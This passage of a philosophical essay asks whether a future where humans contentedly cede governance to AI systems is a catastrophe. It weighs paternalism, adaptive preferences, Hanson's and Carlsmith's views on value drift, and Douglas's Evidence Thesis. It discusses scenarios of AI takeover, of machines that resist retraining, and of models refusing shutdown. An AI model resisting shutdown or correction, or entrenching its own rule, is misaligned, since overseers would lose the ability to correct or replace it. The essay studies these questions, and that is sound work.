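The comparison with moralism is weaker if the value at stake lies in other people's lives. Someone who thinks far more people would have flourished under a self-governing humanity is weighing one group's preferences against another's interests, as legislators routinely do. But those who would have flourished are merely possible people. If they have no claim to exist, as Rossi's reply assumes of the contented people, their absence wrongs nobody, and the argument has to appeal to an impersonal loss rather than to anyone's rights.

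### Arrogance, well-being and disrespect

Davies sets out three common objections to paternalism, and each applies differently to a future population.

One objection to paternalism is that paternalists are arrogant about what they know. Mill thought that people are the best authorities on their own feelings and circumstances, so if an adult has the relevant facts and decides that something suits her, others should normally believe her. This objection seems stronger the further the paternalist is from the people being judged. A neighbour can at least watch how someone lives, whereas nobody today has met a person from the contented society. Anyone who insists that such people must secretly be miserable is guessing about feelings that, on Mill's view, those people know best.

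But their authority has limits. A woman in the contented society knows better than anyone in 2026 whether she enjoys her life, though she can't learn from that what a self-governing humanity would have achieved with the resources of the solar system, or whether the machines are managing those resources well. Someone who claims that the future has lost most of its value disagrees with her about those questions and can accept everything she says about her feelings. She has only partial authority on what she would want with better information, because the question concerns her own preferences but depends on circumstances she has never been in.

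The objection from well-being is that interference may make people unhappy, or that choosing for oneself may be part of a good life even when one chooses badly. Preventing a handover would cause later people little unhappiness from interference, since they would grow up without AI rule and would be unlikely to feel interfered with. It might upset present people who are eager to delegate, and their unhappiness has to count.

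The other form of the objection creates a difficulty for the critics, because if control over one's life is part of living well, people in the contented society may lack some of that control. Critics can reply that private choices give people enough control, but that is also a view about what is good for people. Someone who relies only on what people say they want cannot use this form of the objection.

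The remaining objection is that paternalism is disrespectful. Davies cites Seana Shiffrin, who contrasts paternalism with persuasion. A persuader offers reasons and leaves the decision to the other person, while a paternalist bypasses that person's ability to judge or act. People today can hardly persuade someone living two centuries from now, except by leaving books. They also cannot humiliate that person the way an officious doctor humiliates a patient.

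*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that state paternalism is less objectionable than paternalism between individuals because the state is more distant from its citizens. General laws are less likely to stigmatise particular people, and they avoid an awkward relationship between the person interfering and the person interfered with. People two centuries apart are even more distant, and a policy of keeping humans in control would not single anyone out. But the paper also warns that paternalistic policies may reveal a sense of superiority or contempt in the people who make them. That warning applies to the literature on losing control, where Sparrow compares people under friendly AI to pets and Krook calls humanity a happy slave. These comparisons are meant to describe a relation of power, but readers could easily take them as a low opinion of people who would be content in it.

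### When people's values change

Davies then argues that all three objections weaken when the person's values will later change. He borrows an example from Bou-Habib of a woman who cares much more about being young than about being old. She spends everything, neglects her health and accepts that her old age will be poor. When she is old, she may still think the trade-off was worth it. Or she may have undergone what Davies calls an evaluative shift and now consider her earlier values mistaken.

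An evaluative shift is more than regret. Someone who loses money on a sensible investment may regret it and still think the decision was right. The old woman rejects the values behind her decision. She might even have foreseen this when she was young and judged the decision worth the later regret.

Davies thinks it is permissible for society to make a young person save for a pension against her will. She knows her present values better than anyone else does, but people who have watched others grow old may be better at predicting what she will care about in forty years. If society left her alone, she could live by her own values in youth but would lack the means to do so in old age. Forcing her to save doesn't treat her as incompetent, because it gives weight to her own later judgement, which conflicts with her present one. Davies says this is only a provisional case for paternalism, which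 other considerations, such as the dangers of state power, may override.

Davies's argument protects the later self from the earlier one, so applying it to a change of values between generations does not support preventing the handover. The old woman has a complaint because she bears burdens that she now rejects and can no longer avoid. In the contented society, most later people reject nothing, so they have no such complaint about the handover.

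Critics can turn the argument against present people. Suppose this generation adopted a constitution that can't be amended and requires humans to make every important decision. Centuries later, most people think AI systems would govern more fairly, and they suffer from human mistakes that those systems would have avoided. They are in the old woman's position, and Davies's reasoning favours them over the ancestors who bound them.

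Those ancestors might say that they had foreseen their descendants' mistaken values and tried to guard against them. Davies considers a young woman who says the same about her own future values. He answers that her claim is no less arrogant than an outsider's claim that her present values are mistaken. One could give the same answer to a defender of permanent human control who dismisses later people's values in advance.

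A reviewer also asked Davies to consider someone who once wanted others to interfere with her at a certain time, but who objects when the time comes. Davies agrees that her earlier wish should not count, because all the burdens and benefits fall on her as she is when she objects. If life under AI belongs entirely to later people, our disapproval of it now looks like that earlier wish. The reviewer allowed an exception if there is some reason to trust the earlier view more, such as that the later desire is not autonomous. A defender of human control would have to show that this exception applies, which depends on how later people came by their preferences.

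The analogy between generations and the stages of one life is imperfect. The young woman can say that the old age at stake is her own, and Davies insists that she remains the same person throughout. Present people's descendants are different people, so present people seem to have less right to bind them than she has to bind herself.

The argument also counts against the handover, because the contented society has no realistic way of taking back control. Davies applies his reasoning to changes of value that are possible as well as those that are certain, provided the harm would be serious enough. He would not forbid a tattoo because its owner might come to find it offensive, but he would consider interfering if someone risked falling below a decent standard of living. If a later generation came to agree with the discontented 5%, it would have to live under a decision that it rejected and could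 not reverse, as it would under an unamendable constitution that it opposed.

Whether the two are equally bad depends on how likely people are to change their minds and how much they would then suffer. People who came to resent a prosperous and gentle AI government might suffer less than people forced to live with incompetent human rulers. That difference would matter on Davies's view, which lets him judge without deciding whose values are correct. On a theory that gives self-government great value in itself, the ranking might reverse.

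### The insult in calling a preference adaptive

Critics also complain that even a sceptic who only passes judgement can use the idea of adaptive preferences to discount what people say without answering it. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if the limits of a person's situation have shaped it, so that the person no longer wants what they cannot have. When people say they are content, the sceptic may reply that they only think so because they have got used to their situation.

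*Precis of The Minority Body* summarises Elizabeth Barnes's argument that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse, although it can make particular lives harder. Much of her evidence is what disabled people say, and opponents often dismiss it as adaptive preference or status quo bias. Barnes calls this dismissal a testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for cases in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credibility than they otherwise would.

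Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, describes two of Barnes's other arguments. The first is that the appeal to adaptation proves too much, because someone could use it to explain away a gay person's claim to be happy being gay. The second is that it begs the question, because on the conception of adaptive preference that Barnes attributes to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, we have to assume that a condition is bad before we can call a preference for it adaptive.

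The charge of begging the question is especially damaging here, because saying that people in the contented society have adapted to a loss assumes that living without control is a loss. That may be true, but people's contentment is not evidence that something has gone wrong with them, so the claim needs an independent argument, such as one about the value of self-government or about who shaped people's preferences and why.

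Feminist critics of development policy have made a similar complaint. Uma Narayan objects to Western writers who treat women in poorer countries as dupes of patriarchy, when many understand the customs they live under and bargain within them. Nussbaum is a frequent target because she uses adaptive preferences to explain why governments should not simply ask whether people are satisfied. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) recounts Nussbaum's example of women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this was bad because they had known nothing else. Terlazzo warns that a theory that wrongly discounts a woman's preferences may also discount her capacity as a moral agent.

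Nussbaum replies that governments should provide capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, and let people decide whether to use them. A government can build a school for adults without making anyone attend. This answers the fear that officials will force people to live in the approved way.

Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's policy answers only half of the complaint, because people are owed two kinds of respect. The policy shows what Terlazzo calls primary recognition respect, since it lets people live by their own convictions. But it fails to show secondary recognition respect if the state adopts an official list of human goods and refuses to recognise conflicting preferences as valuable. Nussbaum later stopped basing her list on a single account of the good life, but Terlazzo argues that her concept of adaptive preference still relies on one.

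Serene Khader also criticises Nussbaum and, according to Terlazzo, considers her way of drawing up the list elitist. Khader nevertheless keeps the concept of adaptive preference and ties it to an account of human flourishing. She answers the charge of disrespect by arguing that people with adaptive preferences can still be autonomous agents, so outsiders who suspect that a preference is adaptive should deliberate with the people who hold it before trying to change anything. Terlazzo doubts that this solves the problem while the concept still relies on an account of flourishing. Present people cannot deliberate with the unborn, which is a reason to be tentative about calling future people's preferences adaptive.

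Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, offers a way to keep the concept while making it less insulting. She separates preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy, and counts only the first kind as irrational. A worker satisfied with half her colleagues' pay may be rational, but her satisfaction does not settle what her employer owes her. On this view, one could argue that people in the contented society are owed a say in how they are governed, without questioning their judgement. That argument would support a charge of injustice, but it would not show that their lives, or the future as a whole, had lost most of their value.

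Marsh sympathises with Barnes but thinks the force of her argument depends on what people claim. If a deaf woman says she is happy and values being deaf, others should believe her. But if she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never led, so her experience gives her less authority. The same is true of a hearing man who feels sure he would have been less happy if he had been born deaf.

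By this reasoning, people in the contented society have great authority when they say they are happy and would not choose to change things. They have less authority when they say they would have been no better off governing themselves. People today have no more authority than they do on that question, since nobody has lived both ways. Marsh also points out that disabled people disagree with one another, and that even if only 5% or 10% strongly disliked their disability, they could lower the average well-being of the whole group. Similarly, the majority in the contented society cannot speak for the discontented minority.

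The charge of testimonial injustice may not apply to judgements about people content under AI control. It requires prejudice, and Barnes supports it with a long record of people misjudging the lives of women, gay people and other stigmatised groups. The contented majority would be nearly everyone alive, and no one has had the chance to stigmatise them. But the record still shows that people often misjudge lives unlike their own, and a life under AI would be so unlike ours that it would be very easy to misjudge.

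Marsh gives another reason to be careful about dismissing contentment as adaptation. Disabled people adapt through the same psychology that everyone has. People are not clearly much happier than they were a hundred years ago, despite living longer and having more money and freedom, and many stay cheerful through illness and loss. Anyone who discounts later people's contentment because it comes from adaptation should therefore discount their own. Adaptation could also explain any satisfaction a citizen today feels with a vote that has almost no chance of deciding an election.

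Marsh also argues from moral risk that the sceptics should hesitate, because if they are wrong, they have hurt and disrespected people for no good reason. For the contented society, trusting too readily is also a serious risk, because a mistake could be permanent. Marsh acknowledges that arguments from moral risk do not always favour one course of action.

### Keeping an option that people may not want

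The critics' objection about autonomy may hold even if nobody insults later people or misjudges their feelings, because keeping humans in charge could deny later people the government they would choose. The obvious answer is to follow Nussbaum and leave them able to govern themselves without requiring them to do it. They could let AI systems make every decision for centuries, as long as they could still take back control.

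Dworkin describes a justification for paternalism that supports this answer, which is that we may sometimes restrict people's autonomy now to protect it in the long run. He reads Mill's case against letting people sell themselves into slavery this way. A man who signs such a contract freely gives up all his later free choices. A generation that permanently handed control to AI would do something similar, and would also make the choice for its descendants. Stopping that generation would be easier to justify than stopping the man, because even strict anti-paternalists defend only choices that concern the chooser alone.

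Begon reports Shiffrin's view that giving people options they have said they would rather not have can be paternalistic, for example when they find too much choice overwhelming or fear temptation. Suppose the contented society still had a mechanism for dismissing its AI government, and 95% voted to dismantle that mechanism because they feared a demagogue would use it. An authority that kept the mechanism for that majority's own good would be acting paternalistically. It would have a better reason if it acted for the other 5%, or for people not yet born, who might want the option later.

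People today who leave the option open are not in that authority's position, because nobody has turned the option down yet. But the ability to govern is harder to keep available than a ballot paper, because it depends on people who know how to run courts, budgets and armies, and on a public able to judge their work. If machines did all of this for a century, humans could still have the legal right to take over but no longer be competent to do so.

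To preserve the ability to govern, some people would have to keep practising, and if too few volunteered, somebody would have to pay or compel them. Compulsory civics lessons for children would be a modest imposition, and most societies already accept something like it. Making adults run a shadow government they considered pointless would be a much larger one. Respect for later people's autonomy therefore gives present people a good reason to pass on a working ability to govern, but much less authority to maintain it over generations among people who understand what they would lose and keep voting to give it up.

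## Why should present values count for people who will hold others?

Anyone who judges the contented society has to use somebody's values, and people who call it a catastrophe use their own. Critics can object to this without calling it paternalism. Robin Hanson, an economist who once worked in AI research, has made the best-known version of the objection. He thinks much of what people fear about AI would happen anyway, because descendants always end up with values their ancestors would have disliked.

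### Hanson's argument from cultural change

In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson starts from three assumptions:

- Human beings are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, roughly as fast as technology and the economy did.
- Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

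If this is true, descendants with very different values will arrive soon, with or without AI. At fifty times today's pace, 40 years would bring as much cultural change as 2,000 years at the present rate. People alive now could therefore live alongside descendants who are strange to them and more powerful. Hanson calls these descendants "unaligned", borrowing the word from AI research.

Hanson compares this ordinary future with the one that frightens people most, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He finds three main differences. The AI is built from metal and mathematics rather than born to parents, the change is faster than he thinks plausible, and a lone AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the ordinary future, older minds might hope to retire and live off their investments, but he warns that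 they can't count on it.

Hanson also thinks that people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world if they had understood them in advance. Fifty years ago, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future and in effect voted against it. If change has been good on the whole, people have benefited partly because they didn't know what was coming. A public that sees the AI future clearly may vote to stop it, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

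In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a Quillette essay, Hanson adds that future AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for the behaviour of a person and their descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of that code has been in culture rather than DNA. He argues that people are now giving AI systems human traits such as laughter, friendship, law and democracy, and that those systems will pass the traits on to the systems they help to build. Hanson thinks fighting one's descendants for being strange is an evolutionary mistake. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space would eventually dominate and might kill those who stayed. Before anyone lives in space, he argues, people have no rivals there to fight and are choosing between different kinds of descendants they might have.

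The appeal to evolution does little to settle the moral question. Natural selection also works against the use of contraception, and few people think that makes contraception wrong. Defining descendants by their culture creates another problem for Hanson. If AIs count as descendants because they inherit institutions such as law and democracy, successors that lost these would be less clearly descendants, and losing them is part of what worries his opponents. The people of the contented society are descendants on any definition, but they have not inherited the practice of governing themselves.

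### Carlsmith's reply

As Carlsmith reconstructs it in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Hanson's argument is that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

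Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, doubts Hanson's factual premises. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into a human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have roughly human values. Hanson also takes for granted that law and social pressure will keep protecting people when AIs hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith also suspects that the ancient Greeks would be less horrified by modern values than Hanson supposes, if they had time to reflect.

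He then grants Hanson's factual claims for the sake of argument. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until later people built a world that present people, after full reflection, would find worthless. Anyone who cares whether the future has value would then have a reason to control it more, including the people who live in it. Hanson has shown at most that it is inconsistent to fear drifting values only in machines. People could become consistent by worrying less about AI or by worrying more about their human descendants, and the fact that values drift does not determine which they should do.

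Hanson might answer that we are glad the Greeks did not dictate our values. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, so their gladness is a poor test. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had not dictated ours. Aristotle defended slavery, but if he would have changed his mind on hearing why nobody is by nature another person's property, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

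That gives the Greeks a reason of their own to leave room for change, but Hanson cannot easily use it, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. If he is right, the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing everything we could tell them. Then it is hard to see why we should follow their example and accept a future that would horrify us in the same way.

We can apply Carlsmith's test to the contented society by imagining that someone alive in 2026 who values self-government learns everything that led later people to stop caring about it, including how well the machines govern. If she would come to agree with them, the change is no catastrophe by her own standards, but if she would still object, she has a reason to try to prevent it. Nobody can run this test in full, and the answer may depend on which arguments she hears first. But the test relies on more than her present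 opinion, and it allows that later people may know something she doesn't.

On this view, present values count because present people have no others to act on. Someone who set aside everything else she cared about to be fair to later people would still be acting on her own value of fairness. She may also value other people's freedom to live differently, so acting on her values need not mean trying to make later people resemble her.

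Hanson describes attempts to control later values as a kind of mind control, and Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But a state that wants its citizens to value self-government will act mainly through schools and broadcasting, which influence people who already exist, so the example doesn't cover most of what the state would do. Carlsmith is still uneasy about steering later people's values, and thinks that anyone working on AI alignment should take this unease seriously.

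### Is it neutral to stand back?

Leaving later people's values alone, as someone who shares that unease might choose to do, would be neutral only if nobody else were shaping them. Addictive AI entertainment changes people's preferences even if nobody plans it, and a ministry that buys AI tutors for its schools also gets whatever outlook the developer built into them. These influences will continue even if people who care about self-government abstain.

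Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about catastrophes in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He wants the future to be "great on its own terms" and thinks it would be a tragedy to lock in the moral opinions of anyone alive today. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs. But he rejects doing nothing as a way to avoid this, because he expects AI to destroy the world if nobody intervenes.

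There is still a case for abstaining. Changing people's values as a side effect of selling them something is different from setting out to change them, and many firms with different aims may leave people more room to think than one authority with a plan. Nobody was in charge of most of the cultural change that Hanson describes. This defence depends on many conflicting influences, so it would be weaker if a few companies' AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

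Abstaining is therefore a choice with foreseeable effects, and critics need to defend it like any other. That doesn't mean anyone may impose their values. Children will pick up values from someone, but a stranger isn't entitled to indoctrinate them just because television would otherwise do it.

Soares's own proposal shows how much power this line of thought might be used to justify. He believes a small group may have to "flip the gameboard" by taking some drastic step that stops everyone else from destroying the world with AI. He thinks the group should then leave the question of how to shape the universe to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. He calls the situation an enormous moral hazard but is fairly optimistic, partly because he thinks people competent enough to align an AI would also tend to see why they shouldn't lock in their own morals. This relies heavily on the character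 of whoever aligns an AI first. A commenter on his essay called planning such an act dangerous and argued for agreements between the major states, which have sometimes concluded arms control treaties within a few years.

In his next essay, Carlsmith describes where distrust of other people's values can lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, argues that value is fragile. If a powerful AI had nearly the right goals but no sense of boredom, for example, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated for ever, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with that future. If small differences in values really destroy all value under extreme optimisation, then his friends are a threat too, and so is everyone else. Even one's own later self might be a threat after reading a book or falling in love, so the only safe ruler would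 be oneself at this moment.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He questions the assumptions behind it and thinks many humans would do much better with the future than a machine that maximized paperclips. The conclusion is also useless as a justification for taking control. If having one's values at stake were enough to justify imposing them, every rival would be equally justified, including later people and AI systems with values of their own.

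### The argument about plastic trees

Environmental writers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Los Angeles County installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs on a boulevard median where a culvert had left too little soil for real trees. Vandals tore some down, and the county stopped planting. In "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" (*Science*, 1973), Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments. Advertising had helped teach them to value wilderness, he argued, and could teach them to value cheaper substitutes. Public policy could guide this learning so that people came to want the environments they were likely to get.

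The contented society could come about in the same way, with self-government in place of the trees. Governing is slow and costly, machines can supply a substitute that feels as good or better, and people can learn to prefer it.

Krieger thought that artificial environments need not leave people unsatisfied, though there is some evidence that the substitutes available so far do less good than real nature. Mongabay's *Replacing natural experiences with technology hurts humans and the natural world* (2009) reports that the psychologist Peter Kahn found people recovered better from mild stress when they saw real nature than when they saw it on a plasma screen. But a better screen might remove the difference, and Krieger also proposed changing the people who look at it. Either change could undermine a defence of real trees that depends on how people respond to them.

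Laurence Tribe, a law professor, saw a weakness in the usual arguments for conservation. *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (Tribe, 1976) explains that most environmental policy assumes that satisfying human wants is the only measure of what is good. On that assumption, if education can remove the want for natural trees, no argument for keeping them remains. Tribe answered that freedom involves choosing what to want as well as pursuing existing wants. People can therefore ask whether they want their children to live in a plastic world and enjoy it. Pointing out that the children would enjoy it doesn't settle the question, because their enjoyment is part of what people are deciding about.

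Tribe wanted the law to recognise rights in natural objects, so that people could defend a forest in court without showing that its loss would harm human interests. But he did not want to treat the present order as sacred, because he thought that would keep today's deprived people deprived. He thought it was as misguided to call plastic trees bad simply because they are unnatural as to say that nobody could object to them once people liked them. He proposed that society commit itself to principles that include procedures for their own revision, though he admitted that this helps very little in deciding actual cases.

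In *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, Sagoff (1974) read Krieger's article as close to a reductio ad absurdum of the utilitarian case for conservation. By the same reasoning, Sagoff wrote, the United States should cut down Sequoia National Park, plant soybeans there, and rebuild the redwoods in plastic nearer to Disneyland, where more tourists could enjoy them. But he was not convinced by Tribe's alternative, which Tribe had published in an earlier version that year. Sagoff argued that utilitarians also allow people to choose among their wants, and that rights for trees would only add the supposed wants of trees to those of humans. In the 1976 version, Tribe expressly denies that this is the purpose of such rights.

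Sagoff's own argument is that what people mean by a word such as "freedom" depends on the examples they learned it from. Americans agree that they value freedom, and they learned what it is from examples such as the eagle, the bear and the wild river. If their main example were a washing machine that saves a housewife work, they would still praise freedom, but they would mean leisure. In Sagoff's view, people owe something to nature because it expresses qualities that they value as a nation. He imagines a developer replying that times have changed and most people now find freedom and power in a highway or a fast car, so new symbols can replace the old ones at a lower cost.

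The developer has a point, because people in the future will have their own literature and examples. Sagoff's account of words still helps explain how people could lose self-government without noticing. People in the contented society might say they govern themselves and mean that the machines consult them and usually do as they ask. They might feel no loss partly because they no longer have a word for what they lost. But a change of meaning can also be an improvement. Athenian citizens could praise freedom while owning slaves, and hardly anyone today wants to restore their understanding of the word.

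The parallel with trees is also imperfect because the citizens of Los Angeles kept the power to change their minds. If a later generation had wanted real trees, it could have voted to dig up the road. People who have learned to do without self-government may have no way to get it back.

### Freedom for people with other values

Freedom is an obvious candidate for something present people can pass on without deciding what later people should want. Schmidt (2023) argues in *The freedom of future people* that liberals who value freedom now should also care about it in the distant future. By freedom he means, roughly, the range of things a person is able to do. Like money, it is useful whatever a person wants. People change over their lives more than they expect to, and the values of people in later centuries may differ from ours far more. The less we know about what they will care about, the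 more reason we have to leave them many options.

This is one of the better answers to why present values should count, because it identifies a present value that serves people who hold other values. Whether it condemns the contented society is less clear. Schmidt expects AI takeovers, and regimes that use AI to entrench themselves, to be bad for freedom, but he also says that AI used well could greatly increase it, for instance by relieving people of unwanted work. People in the contented society have a very wide choice of how to live. They lack the option of governing, but no individual ever had that option alone, and by a simple count of options each of them may be freer than anyone today.

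Schmidt assumes that a good measure of freedom depends partly on the quality of the options. Someone then has to decide how good the option of taking part in government is. Many people today would rate it highly, but most people in the contented society would not, so measuring freedom brings back the disagreement it seemed to avoid.

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the EA Forum, warns against "cosmic-scale paternalism" and asks whether present people may prevent a future in which their descendants choose to live in digital pods with AI companions. It argues that even well-meant efforts to preserve certain moral priorities could confine later people to our idea of what is best. It recommends that present people act like gardeners, who prepare the soil without knowing exactly what will bloom, rather than like architects. But gardeners also pull up weeds,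 as the essay mentions, and present people would have to use their own values to decide which futures to prevent.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that advanced AI could allow one set of values to last indefinitely, and he argues for a world that keeps exploring moral ideas. He accepts that, paradoxically, preventing the lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions, such as those that protect free speech. Similarly, a tolerant society may have to refuse to tolerate some of its enemies.

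Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that leaving the future free also leaves torture possible. Soares hopes that a good process of reflection would reach much the same conclusions whoever started it. Choosing the process would then not impose one group's values on everyone else. Carlsmith, writing about Yudkowsky's similar hopes, calls strong convergence between human values a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If people's values would not converge, choosing how later people will reflect partly determines what they will conclude.

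### How far different measures bind later people

No measure leaves later people's values entirely untouched, but measures differ greatly in what later people would have to do to escape them.

| Measure | Example | What later people must do to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing them | Records of how people governed themselves and why they valued it | Ignore the records |
| Preserving institutions | Elections and courts that humans still run | Vote to replace them |
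| Requiring renewed consent | An AI government whose mandate ends unless voters renew it | Repeal the requirement |
| Entrenching rules | A constitutional ban on AI government that no legislature can amend | Replace the constitution |
| Fixing values in AI systems | Machines that enforce a set of values and resist retraining | Regain control of the machines |

Records would give people in the contented society some idea of the alternative to their way of life without binding anyone. But they could not preserve the skill of governing, and they would do little good if an AI system chose what everyone read. Working institutions do more, but they also influence people more, since children who grow up with elections will tend to think elections are normal. Children have to grow up with some institutions, though, and ones with elections at least include a way to get rid of them.

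Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. He thought that letting later people repeal what they had inherited was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a law in force against the will of the majority.

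Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may fairly inherit some of the debts that paid for those improvements. He feared that a government with a fixed expiry date would lose people's respect, that property would lose value as the date approached, and that the country might end up with no government at all. He thought people tacitly consent to established laws when they do not revoke them.

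The contented society would satisfy neither Jefferson nor Madison. Jefferson would require its people to renew the machines' mandate, which they never do. Their silence cannot count as tacit consent in Madison's sense, because they have no realistic way to revoke the arrangement. But a permanent ban on AI government would also violate Jefferson's principle that every law should expire after 19 years. Defenders of human control who rely on Jefferson have to accept that later people may let the ban lapse.

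Madison's practical worries would be more serious under AI government than in 1790, because a population that had lost the ability to govern might renew the machines' mandate every time out of fear of the alternative. Requiring renewed consent therefore works only if human institutions still function.

Entrenched rules are harder to justify, but they differ in whom they restrain. Germany's constitution has an "eternity clause" that puts certain principles beyond amendment, although it allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution in its place. Schmidt describes a ruling in which the German Constitutional Court rejected the government's climate legislation, holding that it violated the constitution's protection of freedom over time by postponing too much of the reduction in emissions. In that case, constitutional rights restrained present people for the sake of later ones. A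 rule against irrevocable transfers of power to AI would do the same, because at any given time it would restrain only those who wanted to bind their successors. A rule that AI may never govern would need a much stronger defence, because it would restrain later people in their own affairs.

Values fixed in AI systems could bind people more tightly than any constitution has. Constitutions depend on human officials, and each generation of judges can reinterpret them. AI systems could apply the same ranking of values for centuries and train their successors to do the same. Carlsmith also observes that training a present-day AI is not like creating a mind from scratch, so his answer to the charge of brainwashing is less convincing for AI systems than for Sally and Bill.

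A recent example is the draft code of conduct for AI models that Microsoft published in September 2026, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to a report in THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code is easy to change, as Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The shutdown rule also helps to keep the code open to revision, because people can replace a model that accepts shutdown with one that has different values.

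But the people who can revise the code work for Microsoft, and future citizens could change it only through the company or the law. Human control of each model also would not keep the public in control, since people can gradually lose their influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

The hardest case for the rule would be a later population that, after a fair debate, voted to put AI systems in charge permanently and remove every means of shutting them down. If the models refused because their training ranked human control first, present values would bind people who had rejected them. If the models complied, the rule would protect human control only for as long as a majority wanted it. Under a compromise, each generation could hand over power for a limited term as often as it liked, but the models would refuse to make any transfer permanent. That would still deny the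 majority part of what it voted for, though for the sake of people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

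## If later people approve, is that evidence the change was good?

A later population that debated AI government fairly and voted for it might have reasons that nobody alive today has thought of. Critics who object to calling the contented society a catastrophe can therefore cite its people's approval as evidence, separately from any duty to respect what they want. Those people have lived under AI government, which people today can only imagine. If nearly all of them approve, perhaps people today should become more confident that the change was good.

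### Douglas's Evidence Thesis

Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, uses this idea to object to slippery slope arguments. Such an argument against a modest step ("Mild") combines a prediction that it will lead our descendants to take a further step ("Extreme") with a moral premise that we should not bring this about. Critics usually attack the prediction, but Douglas accepts it and uses it against the moral premise. His Evidence Thesis is that if our descendants would choose Extreme, this is some evidence that we should bring it about.

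His historical example is a Protestant preacher who opposed freeing American slaves because black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. The preacher could have asked why later Americans would choose black men for those offices. They would do so because they had judged correctly, so his prediction was evidence against his view.

The thesis follows from three propositions:

- If our descendants would choose Extreme, that is evidence that they would sincerely believe they should.
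- If they would sincerely believe it, that is evidence that they would be right.
- If they would be right to do Extreme, that is evidence that we should bring it about that they do.

Douglas uses "evidence" in a weak sense, to mean an initial reason to believe something. Other reasons may outweigh it, or it may turn out to give no support at all.

People often act from weakness of will, under coercion or without thinking, so their choices do not prove what they believe. But people who believe they should do something are generally more likely to do it, which is enough for the first proposition.

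The step from belief to truth is harder. Most people would trust a meteorologist about tomorrow's rain and ignore a clairvoyant about the end of the world, so Douglas has to show that our descendants are more like the meteorologist. The disagreement alone cannot show this, since it would arise whether they knew better or we did. But our descendants will have the advantage of having lived with Mild, so they will know something about its risks and benefits. They will probably also have heard more arguments about it, because adopting a practice tends to stimulate debate.

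On some moral theories, what people should do depends on their aims at the time or on the norms of their culture. Our descendants could then be right to do Extreme even though we were right to prevent it. Douglas replies that their being right would be no evidence either way on such a theory, but would be evidence for Extreme if some things are objectively good. Anyone unsure which kind of theory is correct should therefore treat it as some evidence for Extreme. A defender of human control who relies only on the values she happens to have could still reject this inference, but she could no longer say that later people were mistaken.

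Defenders of a slippery slope argument can discount later approval by adding that the first step would corrupt our descendants, either by making them worse judges or by stopping them from acting on their judgement. If one packet of cigarettes would turn someone into a regular smoker, he need not treat his later smoking as a sign that smoking is good, because the likely explanation is addiction. But if letting the police put cameras on street lamps would lead later people to let them archive the recordings, the explanation may be that people had seen what the recordings were useful for. Douglas advises asking why the first step would lead to the second, though this leaves open what counts as corrupting someone's judgement.

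The thesis doesn't matter when we are confident enough of a moral conclusion. If voluntary euthanasia would lead doctors to kill patients against their will, nobody would take this as a sign that such killing was acceptable, and anyone who believed the prediction would already suspect corruption. The thesis is strongest when the moral premise is uncertain, as in the argument that gene therapy will lead to genetic enhancement. It is similarly uncertain how we should judge the contented society, so both its defenders and its critics have to take the thesis seriously.

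### From the first delegation to the last

Suppose a modest step would let an AI system set hospital budgets while a minister can overrule it, and an extreme step would give AI systems every large decision with no realistic way to reverse the change. In the case most favourable to the critics, people live with AI budgets for thirty years, waiting times fall, bribery stops, and voters extend the system to schools and courts. Those voters would know much more about AI administration than anyone does now, and it would be arrogant to ignore them.

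But a gradual handover might give people little chance to choose what they believe in. In the scenarios Duvenaud and others describe, firms and governments delegate because their rivals do. A minister who gives up control of the budget because neighbouring states have done so may wish that none of them had, so the decision is poor evidence of what the minister believes. Approval that people express later, when competition no longer pressures them, would be better evidence of what they believe.

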